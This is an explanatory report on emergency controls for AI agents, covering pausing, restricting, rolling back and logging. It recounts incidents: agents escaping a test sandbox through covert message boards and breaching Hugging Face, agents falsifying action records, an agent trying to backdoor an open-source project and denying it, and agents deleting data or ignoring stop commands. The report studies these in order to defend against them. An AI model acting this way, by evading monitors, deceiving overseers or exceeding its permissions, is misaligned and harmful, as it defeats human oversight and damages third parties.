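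If shutting down the whole service costs £20,000 and only one session is harmful, the bank should be more than 95% sure before it acts. If the evidence points to a shared fault that affects 50 sessions, the shutdown would prevent £50,000 of harm and the threshold drops to 29%.

A pause can be triggered on weak evidence when it is easy to undo. A pause that would leave a money transfer stuck halfway between two accounts is harder to undo, so it needs stronger evidence.

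### Exposure

The same reasoning applies to time. Exposure depends on the rate of harm and on three delays:

exposure = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the switch to take effect)

The refund agent was issuing 12 wrong refunds an hour, which lost the retailer £480 an hour. Suppose the retailer adds an automatic check that compares the names on orders and accounts every 15 minutes. The retailer can set the check to alert a clerk, who takes up to half an hour to decide what to do, or to pause payments at once and let the clerk decide afterwards. Either way, the pause takes a minute to take effect.

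| Arrangement | Longest delay before detection | Delay after detection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk compares complaints | 140 minutes | 10 minutes | £1,200 |
| Check alerts clerk, who decides | 15 minutes | 31 minutes | £368 |
| Check pauses payments, then clerk decides | 15 minutes | 1 minute | £128 |

Pausing first saves up to £240 on each real fault, but every false alarm holds up about 60 refunds for half an hour, which most customers wouldn't notice.

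The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. If a fault spreads, each further hour of delay does more harm than the one before, and the most harm can result when staff set aside an early warning.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes what its staff noticed and when they acted.

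An internal team saw the first signs in late May, when an agent exchanged messages with others through a shared software service and reached the internet against the rules. On 27 June a cybersecurity monitor raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and they kept it for another week.

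They lost it because they had overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. The outage set off another alert. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service and fixed the known weaknesses. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling this response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although the responders of 27 June had already identified the board.

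Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Minutes after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and later that day they set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

The repair had closed one way out but hadn't changed what led agents to look for one. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

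Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its statement, carried in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the whole operation to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that the statement described the company's own agents.

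At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the shared service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. On 20 July responders connected the activity to Hugging Face, and by then they had blocked new ExploitGym runs. Staff reported on 23 July that they had finished shutting down everything that used the main research model, but they found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

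Observers disagree about the main failure. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, emphasizes warning signs that OpenAI missed. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the monitoring was inadequate and that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. Each account is right about a different period. On 27 June, the detection system raised a true alert, but the people who looked at it let the run continue. From 8 to 19 July, there was no alert to act on. Agents had been back on the internet for about 281 hours when responders began to stop the runs, and less than 6 of those hours came after the alert.

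Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have repaired the service and restarted the tests a week earlier with the same result. But it would have given staff a reason to ask why agents were talking to each other. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, uses the slightly firmer "should have".

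Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 had used it by 13 July, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The harm accumulated unevenly, so stopping the agents on 8 July would have prevented far more of it than stopping them on 11 July. The attack wound down after many runs ended early on 12 July, before OpenAI had noticed it. The investigators do not know why the runs ended then.

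Their findings also matter for monitors that read a record of an agent's actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record so that a step looked like something else. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a monitor is safer if it works from records that the agent cannot write to.

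The agreed scope of this independent check excluded OpenAI's response and planned remedies, so OpenAI is the only source for who knew what on 27 June and 19 July. Wijk and colleagues also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Pausing unless someone can rule out a fault

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had not run them on these tests. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools that involve a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes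 that the alert is false.

Under the new rule, doubt is enough reason to pause a run. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. On 19 July, if the alert at 12:03 had counted as severe and paged someone immediately, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

That reconstruction has two problems. First, responders linked the 19 July alert to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools that halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task, which would let staff stop a whole category without first finding the run responsible. The second problem is deciding what counts as a false alert. The 27 June alert was accurate, and responders could explain it because agents in a hacking test were doing something that looked like hacking.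 Such an explanation can seem like a reason to dismiss an alert. The rule will work only if staff don't take knowing which test caused an alert as proof that the agent's actions were allowed.

OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but hard to assess, because the company tuned its monitor to recognise this kind of behaviour while reviewing the incident, and a monitor usually does well on the case it was tuned on. OpenAI's two reports also give no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many other pages the staff would have been handling that day.

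The rule still depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on infrastructure that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short period. A dead man's handle works the same way, stopping a train when the driver lets go. To be reliable, the timer has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach, and a monitor that stops reporting has to count as an alert. Otherwise, if an agent disabled the monitor or the network failed, it would look as if nothing had gone wrong.

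Even a rule that works perfectly allows further damage before people act. With up to 30 minutes to notify people and 30 more for them to decide, the refund agent could lose its owner another £480 after the monitor first detects the fault. A deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS would be complete before anyone was paged.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a similar incident took place at AISI, where staff were testing seven models on simulated company networks. The tests ran with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a single line of activity by one agent, so these were not 19 independent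 failures. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The testing team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

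That is much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, although AISI had 122 runs to stop, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI's staff stopped all related tests before they knew which runs had misbehaved. This made sense because no customers were waiting on the tests, so a broad stop caused little disruption.

Yet the fast response did little to reduce total exposure. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the main agent's campaign lasted 34 hours. During that time, people outside AISI prevented the worst outcome. A bystander warned publicly on the project's own page that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer refused it. The agent replied to the warning with a denial. AISI learned of the attack from its network alarm. Anyone who runs agents on the open internet could shorten this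 delay by making clear whose agents they are and where to report them, though an agent that invents identities, as this one did, can defeat that.

AISI acknowledges that live monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The earlier formula supports this. If 10 of 122 runs are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about eleven alerts, and nine or ten would be real, even though the same monitor swamps the bank with false alerts. The rate of harmful runs may not hold elsewhere, since AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly, making them seem unsolvable by permitted means. But where misbehaviour is this common and a pause does so little harm, there is little reason to wait for a person before pausing.

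A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the exercise, and it gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the agent's claim that its targets were part of the exercise would clear an attack it should have stopped. This is a reason to let certain actions, such as contacting a stranger, trigger a pause whatever explanation the agent gives.

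### What automatic pauses cost

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a training run needs. The company uses this extra computing whether or not anything goes wrong.

Stopping is more disruptive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned run on hold. In mid-August it was still holding back many projects involving cybersecurity or its next model, Astra, until they met a stricter standard. Managers ordered those pauses after a real incident, so the figures don't measure the disruption from a false alarm, but they show why a team with a deadline might want a monitor's threshold set high.

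False alarms also come in bursts. If an update to the bank's monitor raises its false-flag rate from 1% to 10%, it will pause 10,000 harmless sessions in a day and give staff 830 hours of checking. They will be tempted to release every session without checking it or to switch off the automatic pause. People can also cause such bursts on purpose. If a suspicious phrase in a customer's message is enough to stop the whole agent, anyone can shut down the service by typing that phrase.

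Most of these harms depend on how much a trigger stops. If it pauses only one session, a false alarm inconveniences one customer, and a prankster who sets it off interrupts only his own conversation. The bank can therefore pause a session automatically on weak evidence but require a person to approve any response that affects every customer. It needs an exception for faults that spread faster than people can respond. For instance, if 50 sessions trip the monitor in a minute, the bank could automatically block the agent from moving money until someone has reviewed the problem.

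If nobody looks, the right default depends on what the agent does. A held refund can wait until morning. But an agent that orders insulin for a hospital can't stop overnight, because a missed order, like a wrong one, may harm a patient. By default, it could repeat the last order a pharmacist approved and refuse any changes until the pharmacist is back.

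## Restricting a software agent step by step

Once a trigger has fired, a person or an automatic rule determines how much to restrict the agent. Many products offer few options. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 published incidents in which an AI system failed the people who used or encountered it. They found that users could hand over a task or shut the system off, but had few controls in between. When the design company Figma learned that its AI tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, it disabled the whole feature. When a German man's smart speaker blared music at 2 am and he could not stop it from his phone, the police had to enter his flat and unplug it.

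Four of the study's twelve kinds of failure concern people's ability to limit, stop or reverse what a system does. One incident can count under several of them.

| What users lacked | Incidents | Of these, incidents where the system led the work |
|---|---|---|
| An easy way to pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 36 |
| Time to step in before the action took effect | 60 | 54 |
| A stop or handover that worked when they tried it | 42 | 17 |
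| A way to undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |

These counts come from public databases that rely largely on press reports, so they can't be used to estimate how common each failure is. The researchers also checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 incidents that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed around 230 in all. All 23 fit existing categories, so the categories are more reliable than the counts.

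In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance that calls for intermediate controls. They want agents to keep working in part when some functions fail, rules to cut an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and operators to reduce its autonomy after failures. The guidance doesn't rank these measures or offer evidence of how well they work. Khan and colleagues propose an order, from slowing individual tool calls, through pausing and isolating the agent, to an irreversible kill switch. They also want each deployment to come with a promised maximum time to halt, for example 200 milliseconds with 99.9% reliability. They describe how they plan to test their framework but report no results.

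### Nine restrictions

The table lists nine restrictions, from mildest to most severe. The order is only approximate. For example, a weaker model with full payment rights can do more damage than a stronger one with read-only access.

| Restriction | What continues | What the operator can still learn | What the retailer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower operation | All the work, at a lower rate | Everything the agent does, with more time to look | Speed |
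| Approval for each action | Whatever a person allows | Each action before it happens | Unattended work |
| Propose-only mode | Analysis and drafts | What the agent would have done | The agent's power to act |
| Read-only access | Look-ups and summaries | How the agent interprets the records | Drafts and updates |
| Withdrawal of tools or credentials | Work that doesn't need them | Whether the agent tries to get round the gap | One or more functions |
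| Less capable model | The same tasks, often done less well | How the substitute behaves | Skill, and a clean record of the original fault |
| Network isolation | Work on data the agent already holds | What is on the machine, if staff can still reach it | Contact with customers and outside services |
| Suspension with state saved | Nothing | The agent's plans and its place in each task | All service, and up-to-date information |
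| Termination | Nothing | Whatever outside records contain | All service, and any unsaved state |

How these restrictions fail depends on details missing from a simple picture of one agent. Suppose the refund agent runs as three copies, one each for web chat, email and the phone line, which together issue the 120 refunds an hour. Each copy can start *sub-agents*, other agents that do part of a job, such as writing to customers. During the morning, the copies have also set the payment system to pay another 60 refunds as soon as the warehouse scans the returned parcels.

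### Slowing the agent and adding human decisions

Slowing the agent reduces the harm in proportion. A cap of 30 refunds an hour cuts the loss from £480 an hour to £120, but 90 more customers join the queue every hour. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because if each copy enforces its own cap of 30, the three copies can still pay 90 refunds an hour together. A rate cap also won't stop a single destructive action, such as deleting a database.

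If a person must approve each action, the agent keeps its credentials but needs permission to use them. Approval is then the only barrier, and an agent can get past it. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug in December 2025, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Even then, an approver with too many requests may approve them all.

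In propose-only mode a person makes each payment, but the agent still drafts it using account numbers from the faulty database, so a clerk who copies those numbers will send money to the same wrong accounts as before. The restriction can also fail to cover sub-agents. The agencies warn that agents may start sub-agents or pass work down long chains that operators can't always see. If a sub-agent that started at 11:00 has its own payment credentials, it can keep paying after its parent loses payment access.

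Read-only access also stops the agent from writing drafts. Khan and colleagues suggest such a mode for a hospital agent that tries to open records outside a doctor's list of patients. The agent could still summarise the charts the doctor is allowed to see, but not alter data or make new queries. An agent that can only read can still do harm. In one of the 695 incidents, somebody phrased a request as routine administration and got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Blocking changes to records wouldn't have prevented this without limits on how much the agent could read and where it could send the results.

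### Withdrawing tools and credentials

The retailer can also remove only the payment tool and let the agent keep answering questions and updating orders. To do this safely, the retailer has to know what each credential allows. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion of live data, and the agent used it to delete the backups as well. If an operator had revoked only the agent's database password, the agent could still have used the token.

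Withdrawing a credential also has no effect if the system keeps relying on an earlier permission check. The agencies give the example of a support agent that keeps using permissions it checked at start-up, which lets an intruder reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with scripted operations on files, uploads, databases and payments. The system rejected none of the 112 operations whose authority was out of date when permissions were fixed at the start of the session, and all 112 when it checked permissions again immediately before each operation. Because a script chose the steps, the test shows that the fresh check works but not how often an agent would try to use authority it had lost.

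Running several copies of an agent complicates this further. If all three copies of the refund agent share one key, the retailer can't cut off the email copy without stopping the other two. Separate keys let the retailer stop any one of them, but it might still overlook a fourth copy that an engineer started for a test. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, keeping a register of approved agents that operators regularly compare with those running, and refusing to serve any agent not on the register.

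### Agents that find another route

When operators remove a tool, an agent may receive only an error message, as it would if the tool had broken. It may then look for another way to finish the task. For example, a refund agent that can no longer send payments might issue gift cards instead.

Ma and colleagues tested how agents respond when tools fail. They gave seven language models twelve tasks, each of which required a protection: copying a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. Each model tried each task three times with all services working, three times with random failures, and three times with failures aimed at the service that provided the protection. The researchers judged the results from the files, uploads and queries, not from the agents' own reports. Of the 756 runs they started, 747 ended normally.

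| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Runs that lost a required protection | Runs that lost it after an injected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services working | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random failures | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Failures aimed at the protection | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

A third of the runs skipped a protection even when nothing was broken. Of the 50 runs that lost a protection after a failure, 39 still finished the requested task, so a monitor that checks only whether the task was finished would have counted those 39 as successes.

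In a second experiment with four of the models, agents often continued with unprotected operations after receiving a valid, signed message that the protection was not in place. This happened in 68 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped its protections in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

The researchers broke protective services, whereas an operator in an emergency takes away the agent's powers, so the results apply to fallback modes only by analogy. The analogy is close when a restriction accidentally disables a safeguard. Suppose the retailer blocks the agent's outside connections but leaves its internal link to the payment system. If the service that matches names to bank accounts is outside, the agent loses that check but can still make payments, much as in the third row of the table.

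Ma and colleagues propose ARGUS, ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools and encodes the requirements. Before each sensitive operation, it checks whether the required protections are in place, whatever route the agent took. In a separate experiment of 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without ARGUS. This result is almost guaranteed by the design, because software that blocks unprotected operations will prevent such losses as long as every operation goes through it.

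The more useful result is that some models finished more tasks when the gate's refusal came with guidance on permitted alternatives. With a bare refusal, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks while the protective service was failing. With guidance, it finished 21 of 33 with the protections in place. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while some other models gained little. A restricted agent may therefore do more useful work if it receives a list of what it may still do. Five of the seven models in the first experiment belong to series released in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

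### Substituting a weaker model

An operator can replace the agent's model with a less capable one, either for everything or only for requests that a filter flags as risky. This makes sense when the danger comes from the original model's abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. It does not fix the refund fault, because the substitute reads the same database and sends money to the same wrong accounts.

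A weaker model isn't necessarily safer, either. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash, the lighter of two models from the same company, kept its protections in all 36 runs with targeted failures. The heavier DeepSeek V4 Pro lost them 22 percentage points more often than it had when everything was working. But GPT-4.1 mini, also a light model, went without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs. The retailer can't infer a substitute's behaviour from its size or price, so it has to test the substitute with the same tools and tasks before it is needed.

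Silently substituting one model for another also misleads people. A customer who receives a worse answer can't know that asking again later might help. A clerk investigating a problem may mistake the substitute's errors for the original's and look for the wrong fault. Every reply and log entry should include the name of the model that produced it, and the service should notify users of the switch.

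### Isolation, suspension and termination

Network isolation stops the agent from sending anything out, including messages to customers. It can also lock out the staff who need to examine the machine, unless they have a separate route in. Isolation blocks only the connections on its list. After OpenAI's staff closed one route to the internet in July 2026, its agents found another within days. For the refund agent, the list has to include any sub-agents that run on another company's servers.

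Suspending an agent preserves more evidence than any other way of stopping it completely. The operator can see which customers the agent was dealing with, what it planned to do next and which sub-agents it had started. But the saved state may also contain the fault, such as a wrong account number, so the agent should look up the facts again when it resumes.

Termination discards anything unsaved, and the agent may not stay off. Hosting software commonly restarts a program that stops unexpectedly, so an operator who ends the copy of the agent that handles email may find a new one running a few seconds later. She has to tell the hosting software to run no copies, and she needs a way to give this order without going through the agent. Wang and colleagues report that Summer Yue's repeated stop commands did not halt OpenClaw, which permanently deleted more than 200 of her emails.

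### Instructions that outlive the agent

From 11:30 the payment system rejects new instructions from the refund agent. It will still pay the 60 refunds already requested that depend on returned parcels, even if the agent no longer exists. If one in ten has the wrong account number, another six payments, worth about £240, will go to the wrong accounts that afternoon.

Wang and colleagues found real cases of instructions that nobody noticed and of actions that stopping the agent could not reverse. An attacker reached the control panel of a cryptocurrency trading agent and queued instructions to move funds, which nobody noticed until about $106,200 had left the wallet. At an Australian telecommunications company, a software bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have brought back the technicians already on the road.

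The retailer should therefore start with the payment system, by putting a hold on everything that came from the agent, its copies and its sub-agents. It should then list what is outstanding, and only after that suspend the agent. If it shuts the agent down first, it may lose the easiest way to find out what the agent had started.

Staff's next options depend on how far each instruction has progressed. A true *undo* restores the earlier state before anyone has relied on the change. A *compensating action* is a new action that makes up for the old one but doesn't erase its effects.

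| What the agent did | What staff can do | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Queued a refund until the parcel arrives | Cancel it | Undo |
| Changed an order record | Restore the previous value, if the system kept it and nobody has acted on the new one | Undo |
| Paid the wrong account | Pay the right customer and ask the recipient for the money back | Compensation |
| Told a customer that the money was on its way | Send a correction and an apology | Compensation |

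If none of the 30 recipients returns the money, compensation costs the retailer £1,200. If a clerk and an automatic script both repay the same customer, the retailer loses the same amount a third time, so each repayment needs a reference number that the payment system will accept only once.

Some effects can't be adequately undone. One agent in the collection, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. Another agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files mostly failed. An action can be reversed only if it leaves behind what the reversal needs. For this reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that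 organisations classify an agent's actions beforehand by likelihood, impact and reversibility, and require a person's approval for those where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Agents that repair their own damage

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) leaves most of the emergency response to the agent itself. The framework adds rules to the agent's working loop. Each rule names a tool, describes in plain English what counts as an incident, and gives repair instructions. After each use of the tool, the agent judges whether an incident has occurred. If it finds one, it stops the harm, tries to restore a safe state and ends its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

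The researchers tested three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They gave each agent risky tasks, counted the resulting incidents and judged the outcomes by hand. The figures below are totals across the risk categories they report.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
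| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 in repairable categories |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The success rates are high, but the code agent's 100% repair rate applies to little more than a fifth of its incidents. The researchers considered repair inapplicable to the other 445 because they fell into categories of irreversible harm, such as deleting sensitive files or posting them online. AIR also checks for an incident only after the action is complete. For the code agent, the check and repair together took about 17 seconds on average, nearly twice as long as the deletion at PocketOS.

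AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%, which would mean thousands of needless interventions at a bank with 100,000 sessions a day. The checks also lengthened harmless tasks by 40% or more.

The new rules appeared to work well. When the researchers ran the same 100 risky tasks three times with the code agent, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. In the simulated home, incidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because every run used the same risky tasks, the results don't show how well the rules would handle unfamiliar dangers or how much legitimate work they would block.

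The agents needed explicit instructions to repair their damage well. When the researchers removed the repair instructions and let each agent devise its own response, the success rate fell by 11 percentage points in the simulated home and by 21 in the browser. Somebody therefore has to foresee the kind of incident and write instructions for it. GPT-5 could also write such rules, but some of them called for impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file.

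More seriously, the agent that caused the incident also decides whether there was one. If a rule tells the refund agent to check that each payment went to the right customer, it will check the faulty database and find no errors. If a clerk then orders it to repay the 30 customers, it will use the same wrong account numbers and lose another £1,200. A second model that reads the same database would make the same mistake. The check needs an independent source, such as the bank's own record of who holds each account.

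A repair can also destroy evidence. One of AIR's example rules, for an agent that has opened a fraudulent email, ends by telling the agent to delete the message. That protects the next reader but removes evidence an investigator would want. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest that it pass cases to a person when its confidence is low. This would not catch the refund agent, because nothing would lower its confidence in the database. It would be safer to have ordinary software hold payments, let the agent propose repairs, and require a person to approve any repair that deletes something or moves money.

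### Rolling back to an earlier version

Operators often respond to a fault by restoring the last version that worked. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that organisations be able to do this for agents. But an old version is safe only if the conditions it worked in still hold.

In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital built up unwanted share positions that cost it more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, but had missed the eighth. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had, years earlier, activated a trading function Knight no longer used but had never deleted. On the eighth server, the marker still activated the old function, which sent out a stream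 of orders without registering that the market had already filled them.

While searching for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored the earlier software, but orders meant for the new code kept arriving with the marker, so the old function started on those servers too.

The retailer could make a similar mistake by restoring last month's version of the refund agent, which would leave the faulty database in place. If the retailer added its check on customers' names only last week, the rollback would also remove the safeguard most likely to catch the wrong payments. The retailer can discover these problems with little risk if it first restores one copy and tests it in propose-only mode, as it would before a restart.

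## Keeping records, displays and controls working during an incident

The retailer's staff can hold payments, save the agent's state or roll it back only if they can see what the agent is doing and get commands through to the systems around it. Emergency measures can take away both abilities. Disconnecting a machine from the network may also cut off its log, and a restart may erase the evidence of why it was needed. Spacecraft engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because nobody can reach a faulty probe near Jupiter to repair it by hand.

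### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault can enter *safe mode*, shutting down whatever it doesn't need to survive and communicate. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995), which describes practice at the NASA centre behind Voyager and Cassini, calls for a "safe, commandable state" that the craft can typically hold for two weeks. The refund agent has a rough counterpart for each part of this design.

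| Part of the spacecraft | In safe mode | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Science instruments | Off | No payments or other actions |
| Stored sequence of commands | Cancelled | Plans and queued instructions on hold |
| Power, temperature control and orientation | Kept | The host machine and its storage keep running |
| Radio receiver | Kept | Staff can still send commands |
| Radio transmitter | Kept, often at a low data rate | Logs and status reports continue, perhaps in less detail |
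| Diagnostic data | Kept, and protected from overwriting | Staff can still inspect the agent's saved state |

Orientation matters because the craft has to point its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at Earth. ESA's *Solar Orbiter prepared for 'worst-case scenario'* (2024) explains that if that probe cannot find Earth, it keeps its heat shield towards the Sun and rolls slowly while transmitting a beacon, which eventually sweeps across a ground station. ESA tested this in flight, after loading commands that would return the probe to normal if nobody picked up the signal.

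When a spacecraft's needs conflict, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory puts the safety of the hardware first, the ability to receive commands second and the ability to send data third. Ground staff can still rescue a silent craft by sending it commands without getting a reply, but they can't fix a craft that can't receive commands, even if its data shows them what is wrong.

The data the craft does send must identify its current configuration unambiguously and show that a fault response is active. Staff must also be able to reconstruct which monitors and responses were active, and when. When New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, shortly before it reached Pluto, its backup computer began sending such data. According to the magazine Astronomy, investigators traced the problem to a timing flaw in a command sequence and found no hardware or software fault on board.

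The craft then waits for people on the ground to diagnose the problem and return it to normal operation. It doesn't restart the cancelled sequence by itself. In April 2025 the Juno probe entered safe mode twice during one pass of Jupiter. NASA reports that it performed as designed both times, but its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. Needless stops can also lose data. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Magellan command error cause lost of four mapping orbits* describes how ground staff sent command files too close together, which put the Magellan probe into safe mode and lost four orbits of radar mapping at Venus.

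Engineers make an exception for critical events, such as the engine burn that puts a probe into orbit. The probe finishes the burn first because it may not get another chance. Similarly, a software agent halfway through moving a database may do less harm by finishing than by stopping.

Safe mode can also stop working because something it relies on changes. According to ESA (2023), the Integral satellite's safe mode needed thrusters that fired for the last time in 2020, so engineers had to develop a new safe mode for a spacecraft that was already 20 years old.

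### Records that the agent cannot change

The spacecraft design has an important gap as a model for AI, because the Jet Propulsion Laboratory doesn't require fault protection to guard against sabotage or operator error. Unlike a failing radio, a software agent can also edit its own records, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

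The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that any deletion of records require a person's approval. Ordinary software between the agent and its tools can do the logging instead. It records each request and result, then sends the entry to a separate machine where entries can be added but not changed or deleted.

The agent's own transcript is still worth keeping, because it shows what the agent was trying to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the advice asks organisations to keep agent transcripts as well as records of access and network traffic, in logs that nobody can alter where possible. If the refund agent's transcript records a cancelled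 refund but the payment log shows that the money went out, the retailer can rely on the payment log.

The retailer also has to decide what happens if the logging machine fails. If the agent keeps running, its actions will go unrecorded, but stopping it would turn every logging fault into an outage. A reasonable compromise is for the payment system to refuse any payment it can't log, while the agent continues to draft replies.

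Before anyone restarts the agent, staff should copy its saved state. That copy may contain customers' details and working credentials. The retailer should revoke the credentials, or an investigator who opens the copy could accidentally cause the agent to resume payments.

### Commands and their effects

A *control channel* carries operators' commands to a system and returns its confirmations. A control must work even if the system it restrains doesn't follow instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The clerk's order to stop refunds should therefore go straight to the payment system, through a login and connection that the agent doesn't use.

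According to Turner, the NCSC warns that to halt an agent, staff may have to restrict its network access and cut its link to the language model as well as stop its process. Many agents call a model that runs on another company's servers, so cutting that link stops the agent from choosing new actions but leaves its memory in place for inspection. Any script the agent has already started will keep running.

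When the clerk orders a stop, she needs to know whether her message arrived, whether the payment system changed its rules and whether payments have stopped. A "command sent" message on her screen confirms none of these. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory prefers direct measurements to calculated ones, and here the direct measurement is the bank's own record of payments. The agent normally pays a refund every thirty seconds, so five minutes without one is good evidence that the stop worked.

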